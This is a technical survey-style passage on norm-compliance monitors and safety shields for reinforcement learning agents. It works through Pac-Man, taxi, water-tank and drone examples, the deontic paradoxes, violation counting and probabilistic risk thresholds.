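The agent learns one Q-value for reward, Q_R, and another for violations, Q_V, where higher is better. Strict lexicographic selection keeps only the actions with the highest Q_V and then picks the one with the highest Q_R. Alcaraz's δ-lexicographic selection relaxes the first step by keeping every action whose Q_V is within δ of the highest.

| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
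| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Strict selection chooses a. With a tolerance of δ = 0.3, the agent keeps both a and c, then chooses c for its higher reward. The tolerance applies again at every step, so small allowances could add up over a long run.

Alcaraz trained agents for 2 million steps on a 10-by-10 grid, with three norms about driving on pavements, speeding and stopping on the road. In the first environment, the trained agent scored 77, against a maximum of 79 without violations. In the second, it reached the maximum of 140.5 by waiting until evening, when an exception let it speed. In the third, the ban on speeding sometimes applied despite its exception, and the agent adapted. The fourth had a shortcut over a pavement tile, which the strict agent did not take. An agent with δ = 1 took it and gained reward, but committed one violation.

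These experiments show that an agent can learn rules with exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. They do not test disagreement between authorities, because no two arguments in the taxi environments attack each other, so the preference order over stakeholders was never used. Alcaraz also compared the two versions of his agent only with each other.

### When the ranking is silent or goes in a circle

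| Method | What people supply | If the ranking is silent | If the ranking is cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | A winner for each pair of rules that can clash | Neither duty follows, so a filter allows both actions | If two rules each outrank the other, both duties follow and the conflict returns |
| Weights | A number for every norm | Plans with equal costs are equally good | Cannot happen, because numbers have an order |
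| Strict ranking | A position for every norm | Norms that share a position need a further rule, such as adding up their violations | Nobody can write the ranking down |
| Argumentation | Each adviser's norms and attacks, and an order of values or stakeholders | Jiminy may be left with several acceptable sets of arguments; π-NoCCHIO treats the norm as not in force | If three arguments attack each other in a circle, π-NoCCHIO's recommended method accepts none of them |

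Silence is therefore not neutral. In π-NoCCHIO, an undecided norm cannot produce a violation signal, so gaps in the order lead to missed violations.

Majority votes on each pair of norms can form a cycle even when every stakeholder is consistent. Suppose the family ranks safety over privacy over legality, the manufacturer ranks privacy over legality over safety, and the regulator ranks legality over safety over privacy. By two votes to one, safety beats privacy, privacy beats legality, and legality beats safety, so the votes give no usable ranking.

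### Who writes the order

All four methods can be criticized for leaving the moral choice to whoever writes the priorities. The smart home calls the police because somebody ranked legality first. Liao and colleagues take the order of values as given and acknowledge that choosing it is an open problem. They expect certification authorities to supply the order for systems that need approval, though users might set it themselves where little is at stake. They also warn that a stakeholder who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

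An explicit ranking at least lets people inspect the choice. The smart home can report which observation and norms led to its decision, which arguments it rejected, and how it compared the values. A family that reads the ranking can predict the call to the police and object beforehand.

This answers a complaint about hidden choices, but it doesn't show that the order is right or that whoever set it had the authority to do so. The methods also differ in how much they reveal: anybody can read "w > q", but it is hard to tell from the penalty of 1,637 that Neufeld and colleagues found for the vegan norm how much that norm matters. In π-NoCCHIO, the operator can remove the advisers after training to keep the stakeholders' information private, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. Alcaraz thinks investigators should need a mandate to reconnect them, as the police do to search a house.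 Passengers would then have no ordinary way to read their taxi's learned priorities.

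## Violated duties and fallback actions

A priority settles a conflict by letting one rule defeat another, so that at least one action stays permitted. When every action breaks an undefeated rule, priorities don't help, and the monitor needs a fallback action. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) calls this situation a normative deadlock. Pac-Man reaches one in the corridor between two scared ghosts, where even stopping is forbidden.

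### The traps in vegan Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues prove that only two configurations force Pac-Man to break the vegan norm. Because the norm base contains only prohibitions, a deadlock can occur only if the ghosts make every available move forbidden. The proof is by cases, based on the number of exits from Pac-Man's cell.

- With one exit, a single scared ghost in that exit is enough. This happened once in two thousand games.
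- With two exits, as in a corridor or one of the maze's 16 corners, it takes a ghost on each side. Nearly all the recorded violations had this form.
- With three or four exits, the proof concludes that one exit is always free, because there are only two ghosts.

The last step of the proof assumes that each ghost blocks one exit, but under the supervisor's range test a ghost diagonal to Pac-Man blocks two. Suppose Pac-Man is on (2,3) and can go north, east or west. A scared ghost on (1,3) rules out West and Stop, and another on (3,4) rules out North and East, which leaves no permitted action. This can happen only if the maze has four open cells in a square, so the proof is sound for mazes whose corridors are all one cell wide. The violation records contain no such case.

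### What a monitor can fall back on

The simplest fallback is to do nothing, which is safe only if inaction is both permitted and harmless. For the trapped Pac-Man, inaction is one of the forbidden moves. In the hospital example, staff must open file X in an emergency, so a monitor that kept the file closed whenever it could not determine whether opening it was permitted would cause a violation. Inaction can also be dangerous without breaking any rule. In one test by Neufeld and colleagues, the supervisor removed Pac-Man's best move and his second-best was Stop, so he could stand still until a ghost ate him.

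Stopping safely may take several actions, because the system must first reach a state where inaction is acceptable. A car on a motorway, for example, has to pull onto the hard shoulder. The monitor therefore needs a controller that can carry out the manoeuvre, and a safe place within reach. Neufeld describes a self-driving car that arrives at a private road it is not allowed to enter. If the road behind it is one-way, it is not allowed to reverse either. The car could wait, but that would block the road without bringing the car any closer to a legal way out.

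If the monitor finds no permitted action, it can hand control to a human, who might find one, for example by asking a property owner for permission to drive through. A distracted driver might need ten seconds to take over, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in that time. The car still has to do something meanwhile, so handing over usually works only together with another fallback.

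If none of these is possible, the monitor can choose the least bad action, which requires a way to compare violations. It can also apply a repair duty, a rule that specifies what the agent must do after breaking another rule. A repair duty gives more guidance than a general comparison, but only for violations that somebody foresaw. If the monitor sends any fallback action to the actuators without checking it, the rules don't constrain that action.

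### Scoring the lesser evil

The normative supervisor compares the forbidden actions by a score. For each action a, it temporarily adds O(a) to the theory, as if the action were obligatory, and runs the prover. Any applicable rule against a then loses. The prover's log shows which rules it applied and which were defeated, and the supervisor calculates:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

Rules whose conditions don't hold don't affect the score. The policy takes the action with the highest score, or the one with the highest Q-value if several tie. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from a principle of economy that Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, discussed in relation to conflicting commands in the Vedas. Under this principle, the norm that conflicts with the fewest others takes precedence.

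A hypothetical case shows the weakness of counting violated norms. Suppose three norms are in force and only two actions are available. Action A injures somebody, which breaks one norm, while action B breaks two minor norms about noise and tidiness, so counting favors A. If the injury norm were instead written as three rules, against breaking the skin, causing bleeding and causing pain, and A broke all three, counting would favor B.

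| Injury norm written as | Score of A | Score of B | Supervisor chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | A, the injury |
| Three rules | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | B, the minor violations |

The choice changes even though the same two actions are available and injury is considered just as serious. In the first version, the supervisor injures a person to avoid some noise and mess. Declaring the injury norm superior would not help, because in defeasible deontic logic a priority only decides between rules with opposite conclusions. "Do not injure" and "do not make noise" cannot both be obeyed in this state, but they don't contradict each other. Neufeld acknowledges that the superiority relation cannot solve this kind of dilemma. The vegan tests could not expose the problem because their norm base had no minor norms to weigh against a serious one.

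### Duties that begin with a violation

Deontic logicians call a repair duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) finds several in the European Union's AI Act. For example, high-risk systems must comply with the Act's requirements. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate.

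The duty in Article 20 applies when a provider believes or has reason to believe that its system breaks the Act, whether or not it does. A provider may therefore have to correct a system that turns out to be compliant, or may overlook a violation and never learn that the duty applies. A monitor has the same problem because a repair rule only takes effect once the labels show a violation.

A violation can also create a duty for someone other than the violator. Under Article 36, if an organisation that assesses AI systems no longer meets the requirements that apply to it, the authority responsible for it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. Similarly, an agent that hands over control after a violation relies on a human to respond.

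### Chisholm's paradox and the gentle murder

Repair duties are easy to state in English but hard to write in standard deontic logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences about a man and his neighbours.

1. He ought to go and help them: O(go).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(go → tell).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬go → O(¬tell).
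4. He does not go: ¬go.

Sentences 1 and 2 imply O(tell), and sentences 3 and 4 imply O(¬tell). These two obligations contradict each other in standard deontic logic, although the four English sentences are consistent.

The arrow is a material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. Moving it in or out of the obligation removes the contradiction but makes one of the sentences follow trivially from another. If sentence 2 becomes go → O(tell), it follows from the fact that he does not go, and so does any other obligation conditional on his going. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬go → ¬tell), it follows from sentence 1, and so does the opposite advice, O(¬go → tell).

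Lawniczak puts Article 20 into the same form by adding that a provider whose system complies must not take corrective action. He notes in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading. That reading removes the contradiction, because the compliant provider is then permitted not to take corrective action instead of being prohibited from taking it.

James Forrester's 1984 paradox has three premises. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently, and Smith does murder Jones. The last two premises imply that Smith ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering him, and standard deontic logic extends obligations to whatever they entail. So Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first premise.

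*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a milder case with the same structure. A cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is a fence, so the duty to have a white one implies a duty to have a fence. Another rule allows a fence if the cottage is by the sea.

This last rule is an exception, so a fence by the sea breaks no rule and can be any colour. The rule about white fences is a repair duty, which leaves the prohibition on fences in place. The owner of a white fence inland has done the best thing possible given the fence, but still should not have it. If a programmer encoded the repair duty as "a fence is permitted if it is white", the monitor would stop reporting white fences as violations.

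### Conditional obligations and compensation chains

One remedy is to make the condition part of the obligation. A dyadic obligation O(p | q) means that p ought to hold given q. To interpret it, logicians typically rank possible situations from best to worst, and O(p | q) is true if p holds in all the best situations where q holds. In the best situations overall, Smith murders nobody, so the general ban on murder is true. In the best situations where he murders Jones, he does it gently, so O(gentle | murder) is also true. The two obligations concern different sets of situations, so they do not contradict each other.

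Once a duty has been violated, a monitor must work out what the agent should do now. It cannot safely conclude O(p) whenever O(p | q) is true and q is a fact. On this interpretation, O(murder | murder) is trivially true, because every situation with a murder contains a murder. If Smith murders Jones, the monitor would therefore conclude that the murder is obligatory. The dyadic logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones deals with such cases by separating ideal obligations from actual ones. Lawniczak used it to encode selected repair duties from the AI Act in a proof assistant, whose automated tools reasoned with them successfully. However, this work checked sample paragraphs offline, without having to produce an answer before an agent's next move.

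Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo proposed a different device in 2006, the compensation chain. For the hospital, a chain might be:

¬open ⊗ notify ⊗ pay

Staff must not open the file. If they do, they must notify the patient, and if they fail to notify the patient, they must pay a fine. The prover moves along the chain only when it has proved that the previous duty was violated, and it never derives a duty to open the file. The chain also treats a completed repair as compensating for the violation. This suits a late fee, which settles the matter between a library and a borrower, but it does not suit the gentle murder case, because killing gently does not compensate anyone for the murder.

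### Can temporal logic express a repair duty?

Many shields use rules written in linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe what holds next, always or eventually along a run. Neufeld and colleagues chose a deontic logic instead, partly because of a 2015 argument by Governatori. As they summarize it, temporal logic cannot accommodate an obligation that arises from a violation and compensates for it.

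In the hospital version of the argument, the first two links of the chain translate naturally as "always, either nobody opens the file or somebody notifies the patient afterwards". A run in which a nurse opens the file and then notifies the patient satisfies this formula, as does a run in which nobody opens it. The formula therefore no longer records that opening the file was wrong. This matters if another norm depends on whether opening the file was permitted, such as "whoever is permitted to open file X may also see the laboratory results". If obeying the formula is the only test of what is permitted, the nurse gains access to the results through the violation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) make a related complaint in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that such logics do not adequately distinguish how an agent behaves from how it should behave.

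Designers using temporal logic can add a label, "violated", that becomes true when somebody opens the file without permission. A temporal formula can then require a notification whenever the label is true, and other norms can refer to it. This resembles Alan Anderson's 1958 reduction of deontic logic to ordinary modal logic with a constant that stands for a violation. The approach works, but it leaves most of the deontic reasoning to something else, which has to decide when the label is true, taking account of every exception and every constitutive norm. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* adds that people may make mistakes when they translate norms into temporal formulas by hand.

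The objection matters little in practice for a short list of norms that never refer to permissions or violations, because the shield only has to separate acceptable runs from unacceptable ones. Neufeld concedes that the deontic supervisor's logic, for its part, cannot handle temporal obligations. This matters because repair duties in real life usually have deadlines.

### Eating a ghost while standing still

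Neufeld and colleagues tested a repair duty by adding one to the vegan norm base, and called the result "passive vegan". The added duty requires Pac-Man to stand still if he eats a ghost. They reran the supervisor on a deadlock recorded in an earlier game, with one ghost directly to the east and another around the corner to the northwest. With the new duty, the supervisor recommended only Stop, because every option broke the ban on eating ghosts, but going west or east also broke the repair duty.

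This is a single worked scenario, chosen because the effect would hardly appear in average scores. It shows that the score can reflect a repair duty, but not how often the supervisor would handle such cases correctly.

When the same supervisor guides training instead of filtering moves, the repair duty has no effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, the agent receives a fixed penalty whenever the prover shows that its action is forbidden. Suppose it must do a, and if it fails to do a, it must do b. Because it can do only one thing at a time, the duty to do a forbids both b and an unrelated action c. The prohibition on b follows from a strict rule, so it overrides the defeasible duty to do b. The agent gets the same penalty for b and c, so the penalty does not favor the repair.

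The paper acknowledges this limitation and considers graded penalties, but notes that some conflicts deserve no penalty. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital obeys the stronger duty and is not to blame for the conflict. An agent whose earlier choices led to the conflict might deserve a penalty for whatever it does next.

### Counting violations

Neufeld used the merchant game to demonstrate the problem. In this version, the merchant is a pacifist who must stay out of dangerous areas. If bandits attack him in one, he must negotiate, and unloading his goods counts as negotiating. He has to cross the first dangerous area to reach the market. After training with the fixed penalty, he avoided the second area but fought the bandits in the first, because fighting and unloading carried the same penalty and fighting let him keep his goods.

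The remedy begins with a new definition, under which an action violates a norm base if the prover can derive O(p) but cannot derive p. Here p can be any statement, not just the name of an action. Neufeld's program counts the number of such p for each action. The agent then chooses an action in three steps.

1. It keeps the actions with the lowest expected number of violating steps from now on, with later steps counting for less.
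2. Among these, it keeps the actions that violate the fewest obligations right now.
3. Among these, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

In the first dangerous area, fighting and unloading tie at step 1, because the merchant breaks a norm just by being there. At step 2, fighting violates two obligations and unloading violates only one. With this method, the merchant unloaded his goods.

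The result depends on a tie at step 1, but the values compared there are learned estimates, which would rarely be exactly equal with random outcomes or a neural network. If the estimate for fighting came out slightly better, the merchant would fight, and the count at step 2 would never matter. Step 1 also ignores how many obligations are violated in each time step, so an agent will prefer one time step that violates five obligations to two successive time steps that violate one each.

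In the injury case, violation counting ignores exact duplicates, because three rules against the same thing yield one unmet obligation. But rules against broken skin, bleeding and pain have different conclusions and are counted separately, so the count still depends on how finely the rule writers divide a norm. If they leave the injury norm whole, A has one violation and B has two, so the agent chooses A and injures somebody. Neufeld leaves weighted violations to future work.

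Under the definition, a duty is also violated whenever it is unfulfilled. If an agent ought to buy milk, not buying it is a violation. If the duty is to buy milk by evening, the program would presumably count a violation at every step until the agent reached the shop.

To speed up counting, Neufeld calculated in advance the number of violations for every combination of relevant labels and actions, which took 484 milliseconds. With this table, 500 training episodes took 3.34 milliseconds instead of 733. But the table doubles in size with each additional label, so this works best for small norm bases. When the trained agent commits a violation, a reporting module can restart the prover for that one state and record what the alternatives would have been.

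### Putting a price on each violation

Hatschka and colleagues let rule writers state how bad each violation is. They use answer set programming, in which a programmer describes a problem by rules and a solver searches for the combinations of facts that satisfy them, called answer sets. A hard constraint excludes a combination, while a weak constraint gives it a penalty with a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight at the highest level, then at each lower level in turn.

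The repair duty for the inland cottage becomes a weak constraint that penalizes any answer set containing a fence but no obligation for it to be white. The solver avoids the penalty by including that obligation, and a hard constraint then ensures that the fence is white.

Another hard constraint excludes every combination in which the agent does something forbidden. Once the fence exists, the answer set therefore cannot include the ban on fences, and the solver incurs the penalty for leaving it out. That penalty is the only trace of the violation, so a monitor built this way has to log the penalties along with the obligations. Otherwise, its records will not show that the fence was banned.

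With explicit weights, the choice in the injury case no longer depends on an accidental count. If the injury norm has weight 3 and each minor norm has weight 1, A's total penalty is 3 and B's is 2, so the solver chooses B. As with the vacuum-cleaning robot's weights, enough minor violations would still outweigh the injury unless the injury norm has a higher priority level. Splitting the injury norm into three constraints would also triple its penalty if each part kept the full weight.

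Hatschka and colleagues used their encoding as the monitor in Pac-Man and tried a norm base called "weak vegan". Under these norms, Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless he has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. The ban on eating the blue ghost outranks the duty to stop, because a scared blue ghost could walk into him while he stands still. The duty to stop also applies after he eats a ghost he was permitted to eat, so it is not always a repair duty.

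Over 1000 games, Pac-Man ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. He won 89.9% of the games with an average score of 1204, compared with 91.2% and 1217 under the same monitor's plain vegan rules. Hatschka and colleagues attribute the lower score to the compulsory stops. But eating 45 ghosts required at most 45 stops at one point each, which would lower the average score by less than 0.05 points. The 13 additional lost games explain the difference much better, because each loss subtracts 500 points and forgoes the 500 for winning. A change of 13 games in 1000 could easily be chance. The published results do not include how often Pac-Man stopped when required, so they do not show whether he carried out the duty.

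## Looking ahead to avoid unavoidable violations

Once two ghosts have trapped Pac-Man, every fallback action breaks the norm, so a monitor has to intervene some moves earlier to prevent a violation. The normative supervisor cannot do this because its range test covers only one step of the ghost's movement. The test checks whether a move could break a norm, but not whether Pac-Man will have a permitted move afterwards.

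### A dead end worked by hand

Suppose part of the maze looks like this, with walls around the labelled cells:

```
          N1
A2   A1   J    E1   E2   E3
```

A1 and A2 form a dead-end alley. J is a junction on a long loop that leaves through N1 and comes back through E3. The only ghost stays scared throughout and moves up to one cell after each of Pac-Man's moves. Under the vegan norm, the supervisor forbids any move that ends on the ghost's cell or next to it. Pac-Man goes west for a food pellet, and the ghost follows.

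| Turn | Pac-Man | Ghost | Permitted moves | Pac-Man's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J | E2 | North, West, Stop | West |
| 2 | A1 | E1 | West, Stop | West |
| 3 | A2 | J | Stop | Stop |
| 4 | A2 | A1 | None | |

Pac-Man complied with the rules on the first three turns but could not on turn 4. The mistake was going west on turn 1, because after that he had no way to avoid a ghost that kept approaching.

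We can find such mistakes in advance by starting from the states with no permitted move and working backwards. We write (A2, A1) for the state where Pac-Man is on A2, the ghost is on A1, and it is Pac-Man's turn to move.

1. (A2, A1) has no permitted move, so it is lost.
2. (A2, J) permits only Stop and (A1, J) permits only West. Either way the ghost can then step onto A1, which gives (A2, A1). Both states are lost.
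3. From (A2, E1) and (A1, E1), every permitted move lets the ghost step onto J, which gives (A2, J) or (A1, J). Both are lost.
4. From (A2, E2), every permitted move lets the ghost step onto E1, so this state is lost too. (A1, E2) is not lost, because Pac-Man can go back to J and leave through N1.
5. Another round adds nothing. From (A2, E3), for example, Pac-Man still has time to get out.

The same reasoning applies to a ghost coming from the north. A monitor with this list removes every move that could lead to a lost state. When the ghost is on E2, the monitor removes West at the junction and leaves North and Stop. When the ghost is on E3, West stays available because Pac-Man can eat the pellet on A1 and return in time.

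*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) applies the same search to a drone that the wind can blow into a building. The search time grows in proportion to the size of the graph of states and moves.

### From a temporal rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues turn this backward search into a general method for building shields. One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. When its inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Up to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

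1. **Write the rule in temporal logic.** G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The water levels give G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). For closing the valve, the formula is G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close), so a valve that closes must stay closed for two more seconds. A matching formula covers opening.
2. **Turn the rule into an automaton.** This is a diagram of states and transitions that keeps track of whatever the rule needs from the past, here the valve's setting and how long it has lasted. A trace that breaks the rule leads to an error state. Existing algorithms can translate any safety property in this logic.
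3. **Model the environment.** A second automaton describes how the water level can change. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the policy is learning to reduce, because energy has no bearing on the rule. The model can be coarse, but it must include everything the real tank might do.
4. **Combine the two into a game.** Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule with a state of the model. In every round, the environment chooses an observation and the agent chooses an action. The tank's game has 602 states.
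5. **Solve the game backwards.** The program starts from the error state and keeps adding states from which the environment can force a violation. The states that remain form the winning region, where the agent can always avoid one.
6. **Remove actions.** While the agent runs, the shield keeps only the actions that lead to the winning region whatever the environment does.

In the tank example, a valve that opens must stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The tank may lose 3 litres after the valve closes, so the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. A monitor that checked one step at a time would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres. A second later the level could be 99, and the agent would have to risk an overflow or close the valve too soon.

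If the agent starts in the winning region, no policy can break the rule while the shield is active, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it removes an action only if the environment could then force a violation within the model.

The guarantee holds only while the environment matches the model. If a fault raised the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that match it. After such a departure, the shield may allow anything. Designers can widen the model to include an inflow of 3 litres per second, but the shield must then forbid opening the valve above 90 litres, which blocks some safe actions when the pipe works normally.

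### Blocking by estimated risk

This kind of shield treats a one-in-a-million chance of an accident the same as a certainty, which can make it very restrictive. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a 5-by-3 grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, an agent that optimized only for reward had a 12.5% probability of falling into the pit. The classical shield prevented every fall but allowed only 2% of the agent's actions.

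Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare risks instead. Let risk(s, a) be the probability of a violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. A verification program calculates these values from a model with probabilities. The shield allows a if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

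The designers choose δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions with up to twice the lowest risk, so if the safest action has a risk of 1%, the agent may take one with a risk of 2%.

Because the threshold is relative, the shield always leaves at least one action available, even when every option is risky. But with δ = 0.5, it allows an action with an 80% risk when the lowest available risk is 40%. If some action has zero risk, the shield blocks every action with nonzero risk, for any δ above 0. In all of Heck and colleagues' benchmarks, a zero-risk policy existed from the starting state, and this shield behaved like the classical one.

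The shield also puts no limit on the total risk. Suppose a route has three legs, with risks taken from an example by Heck and colleagues. Each of the first two legs offers a safe detour or a shortcut with a 10% risk of a crash, and the last leg always has a 10% risk. The total risk is 10% with no shortcut, 19% with one and 27.1% with both. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both shortcuts, because 0.5 × 19% is below 10% before each one. If the designers wanted a total of at most 20%, the shield should allow the second shortcut only to agents that skipped the first, which requires remembering earlier choices.

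### Why a risk limit forces a choice

Heck and colleagues also prove that for any limit between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield, even one with memory, can keep every policy within the limit without interfering with any policy that already meets it.

The proof needs only two branches. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into the left or the right room. Each room offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. A policy can choose the disastrous action in either room alone and stay within the limit, but choosing it in both rooms exceeds the limit.

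Now the agent is in the left room and proposes the disastrous action. A limit on probability applies to all the runs that could happen, but a monitor observes only one, so the shield cannot tell what the agent would have done in the right room. If it blocks the action, it may be interfering with a compliant policy. If it allows the action, it has to block disaster in the right room, which interferes with the other compliant policy.

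The paper's new shields give up some permissiveness to keep risk within the limit. They start by allowing only the safest actions, then add riskier choices one at a time, each tied to the history that led to it, as long as the worst-case total does not exceed the limit. The offline version builds the list of allowed choices from recorded runs. The online version builds it while the agent operates, but a newly added choice takes effect only in the next episode. If it took effect at once, the shield would allow disaster in whichever room the agent entered first, so it would not block the policy that chooses disaster in both rooms.

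The table gives results for two agents trained for reward alone. One delivers packages by drone, with a limit of 20%, and the other manages a device's power, with a limit of 5%. The "additive" shield is a variant of Jansen's that allows a fixed margin above the lowest risk.

| Shield | Drone: bad outcomes | Drone: actions allowed | Power: bad outcomes | Power: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
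| None | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 77.1% |
| Additive | 24.0% | 100% | 47.9% | 100% |
| Online | 16.0% | 53.8% | 4.7% | 83.9% |
| Offline | 20.0% | 65.6% | 5.0% | 84.8% |

In both tasks the additive shield blocked nothing, so it left the risk above the limit. It did better with a drone that moved at random, where it allowed 83.9% of actions, compared with 72.2% for the offline shield, and had 5.2% bad outcomes. But its designers couldn't have relied on that result beforehand.

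### Simulated outcomes and "danger" norms

A robot can also look ahead by simulating the outcomes of its possible actions. The roboticist Alan Winfield's consequence engine runs an internal model of the robot and its surroundings for each candidate action, evaluates the predicted outcomes, and passes the results to the component that selects the action. Each simulation starts from the current state, so there is no need to list every possible state in advance.

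The result depends on how the simulator models the other agents. Suppose it simulates West, West, Stop in the alley, with a ghost that moves to a random neighbouring cell each turn. The probability that the ghost reaches A1 by turn 4 is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/12. A single simulation would therefore miss the trap 11 times out of 12. Ten simulations would all miss it about 42% of the time, and fifty would all miss it about 1% of the time. The backward search always finds the trap, but it also rules out West however unlikely the ghost is to follow.

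Neufeld and colleagues hand-coded this foresight into the norm base. Constitutive norms mark certain cells as "danger" and define when a ghost counts as near them. A regulative norm forbids entering danger while a ghost is near, and further rules turn this into bans on particular moves. The rules were meant to avoid the two situations in which the vegetarian Pac-Man could end up eating a blue ghost: when the ghost traps it in a dead end, and when both enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment.

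The recorded drop from 0.01 to 0.00 blue ghosts per game was a difference of one ghost in 100 games, and in the 1000-game tests there were none even without the rule. The rule's effect on the win rate is just as unclear, since the rate fell from 94% to 87% with the rule in the short tests but rose from 89.3% to 90.1% in the long ones.

Pac-Man won few games under two stricter versions, in which Neufeld and colleagues used the vegan norms and dropped the condition about a nearby ghost. When they marked the power pellets' own cells as danger, he ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of his games. One reason was that he could not escape across a pellet, which created new dead ends where ordinary ghosts could corner him. When they marked whole regions of 3 by 4 cells, he could not reach some of the food and won no games.

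A designer who writes danger norms does the backward search by intuition, and can easily ban too much or miss a trap. Neufeld and colleagues concede that feasible rules of this kind may not always exist, and say a mechanism for planning ahead would be desirable.

### What lookahead costs

Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shields quickly. The shield for a 15-by-9 grid with one moving opponent took 0.6 seconds, and the one for a 9-by-9 grid with bombs took 2 seconds. But each additional moving object multiplies the number of states. Pac-Man and two ghosts on 220 cells have up to 220³ combinations of positions, or about 10.6 million. A third ghost raises this to 2.3 billion and a fourth to about 515 billion, not counting how long each ghost stays scared. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more.

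Leaving out details that don't affect safety shrinks the model the most. The 97 food pellets alone have 2⁹⁷ combinations of eaten and uneaten, about 1.6 × 10²⁹, but a rule against collisions doesn't depend on them. Jansen and colleagues give the shield a model without such details, and in their experiments it was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one. This works less well if the norm base is broad, because each additional norm may require putting some of the details back.

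Guarantees on total risk require more computation and memory at run time. On the smaller of two drone benchmarks, with 1,859 states, the classical shield of Heck and colleagues answered about 2,700 queries per second and the online shield about 700. On the larger, with 87,000 states, they answered 2,200 and 900. The online shield needed up to 432 MB of additional memory, and the classical one up to 10.5 MB. Either would be fast enough for a robot that acts every 50 milliseconds. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall note in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that strict guarantees often rely on linear programming, which scales poorly. Their more scalable method is for cases where the designers already know how actions affect safety. Nobody has a safety model that covers everything a language agent's tool calls can do, so planning checks for those agents take other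 forms.

Designers can also shorten the horizon, the number of steps that the shield looks ahead. Some online shields explore only the next few steps from the current state while the agent runs, instead of solving the whole game beforehand. In probabilistic models, a limited horizon is often necessary because even a very unlikely accident will eventually happen over unlimited time. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission or the battery life.

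A horizon chosen to save computing time may be too short to detect a trap. Jansen and colleagues found that looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop three or four ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. In the alley, a monitor that looks three moves ahead would still permit West, because Pac-Man runs out of permitted moves only on turn 4. Each additional cell in the alley would delay that by another turn.

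## How the policy and the monitor affect each other

Even a monitor that looks far ahead can work badly with a policy trained without it. The policy learned its Q-values with every move in the game available. Those values don't change when the monitor removes a move, so the policy keeps heading for places where the monitor will stop it.

### A policy that keeps proposing a blocked move

The "cautious" norm base, which forbids Pac-Man from entering the power pellets' cells, cut his win rate to 13.9%, even though he can finish the maze without eating a power pellet. His best score was 1340 points, close to the maximum of 1370 possible without eating ghosts.

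Neufeld and colleagues blame the policy as well as the new dead ends around the pellets. Suppose East, which leads through the pellet's cell, has the highest Q-value and Stop has the second highest. The monitor removes East, so Pac-Man stands still. Because he hasn't moved, the Q-values stay much the same on the next turn and he stops again. This continues until the ghosts have moved far enough to change the ranking, and one of them may eat him first. The policy's features probably make this worse, because one of them is the distance to the nearest food pellet. If the shortest path runs through the forbidden cell, this feature keeps favouring the blocked move.

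No policy could have won under the "over-cautious" norm base, which put some of the food out of reach. The published results don't show how much each cause contributed under the cautious norm base. To find out, somebody would have to train a policy under those norms and count its wins.

### Masking forbidden moves during training

One remedy is to switch the monitor on during training, as Alshiekh and colleagues do with their shields. In Q-learning, the agent updates its estimate after every move:

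Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, or only the permitted ones when the monitor is on. Any value lost by blocking an action in s′ therefore also lowers the estimates for the actions that lead to s′.

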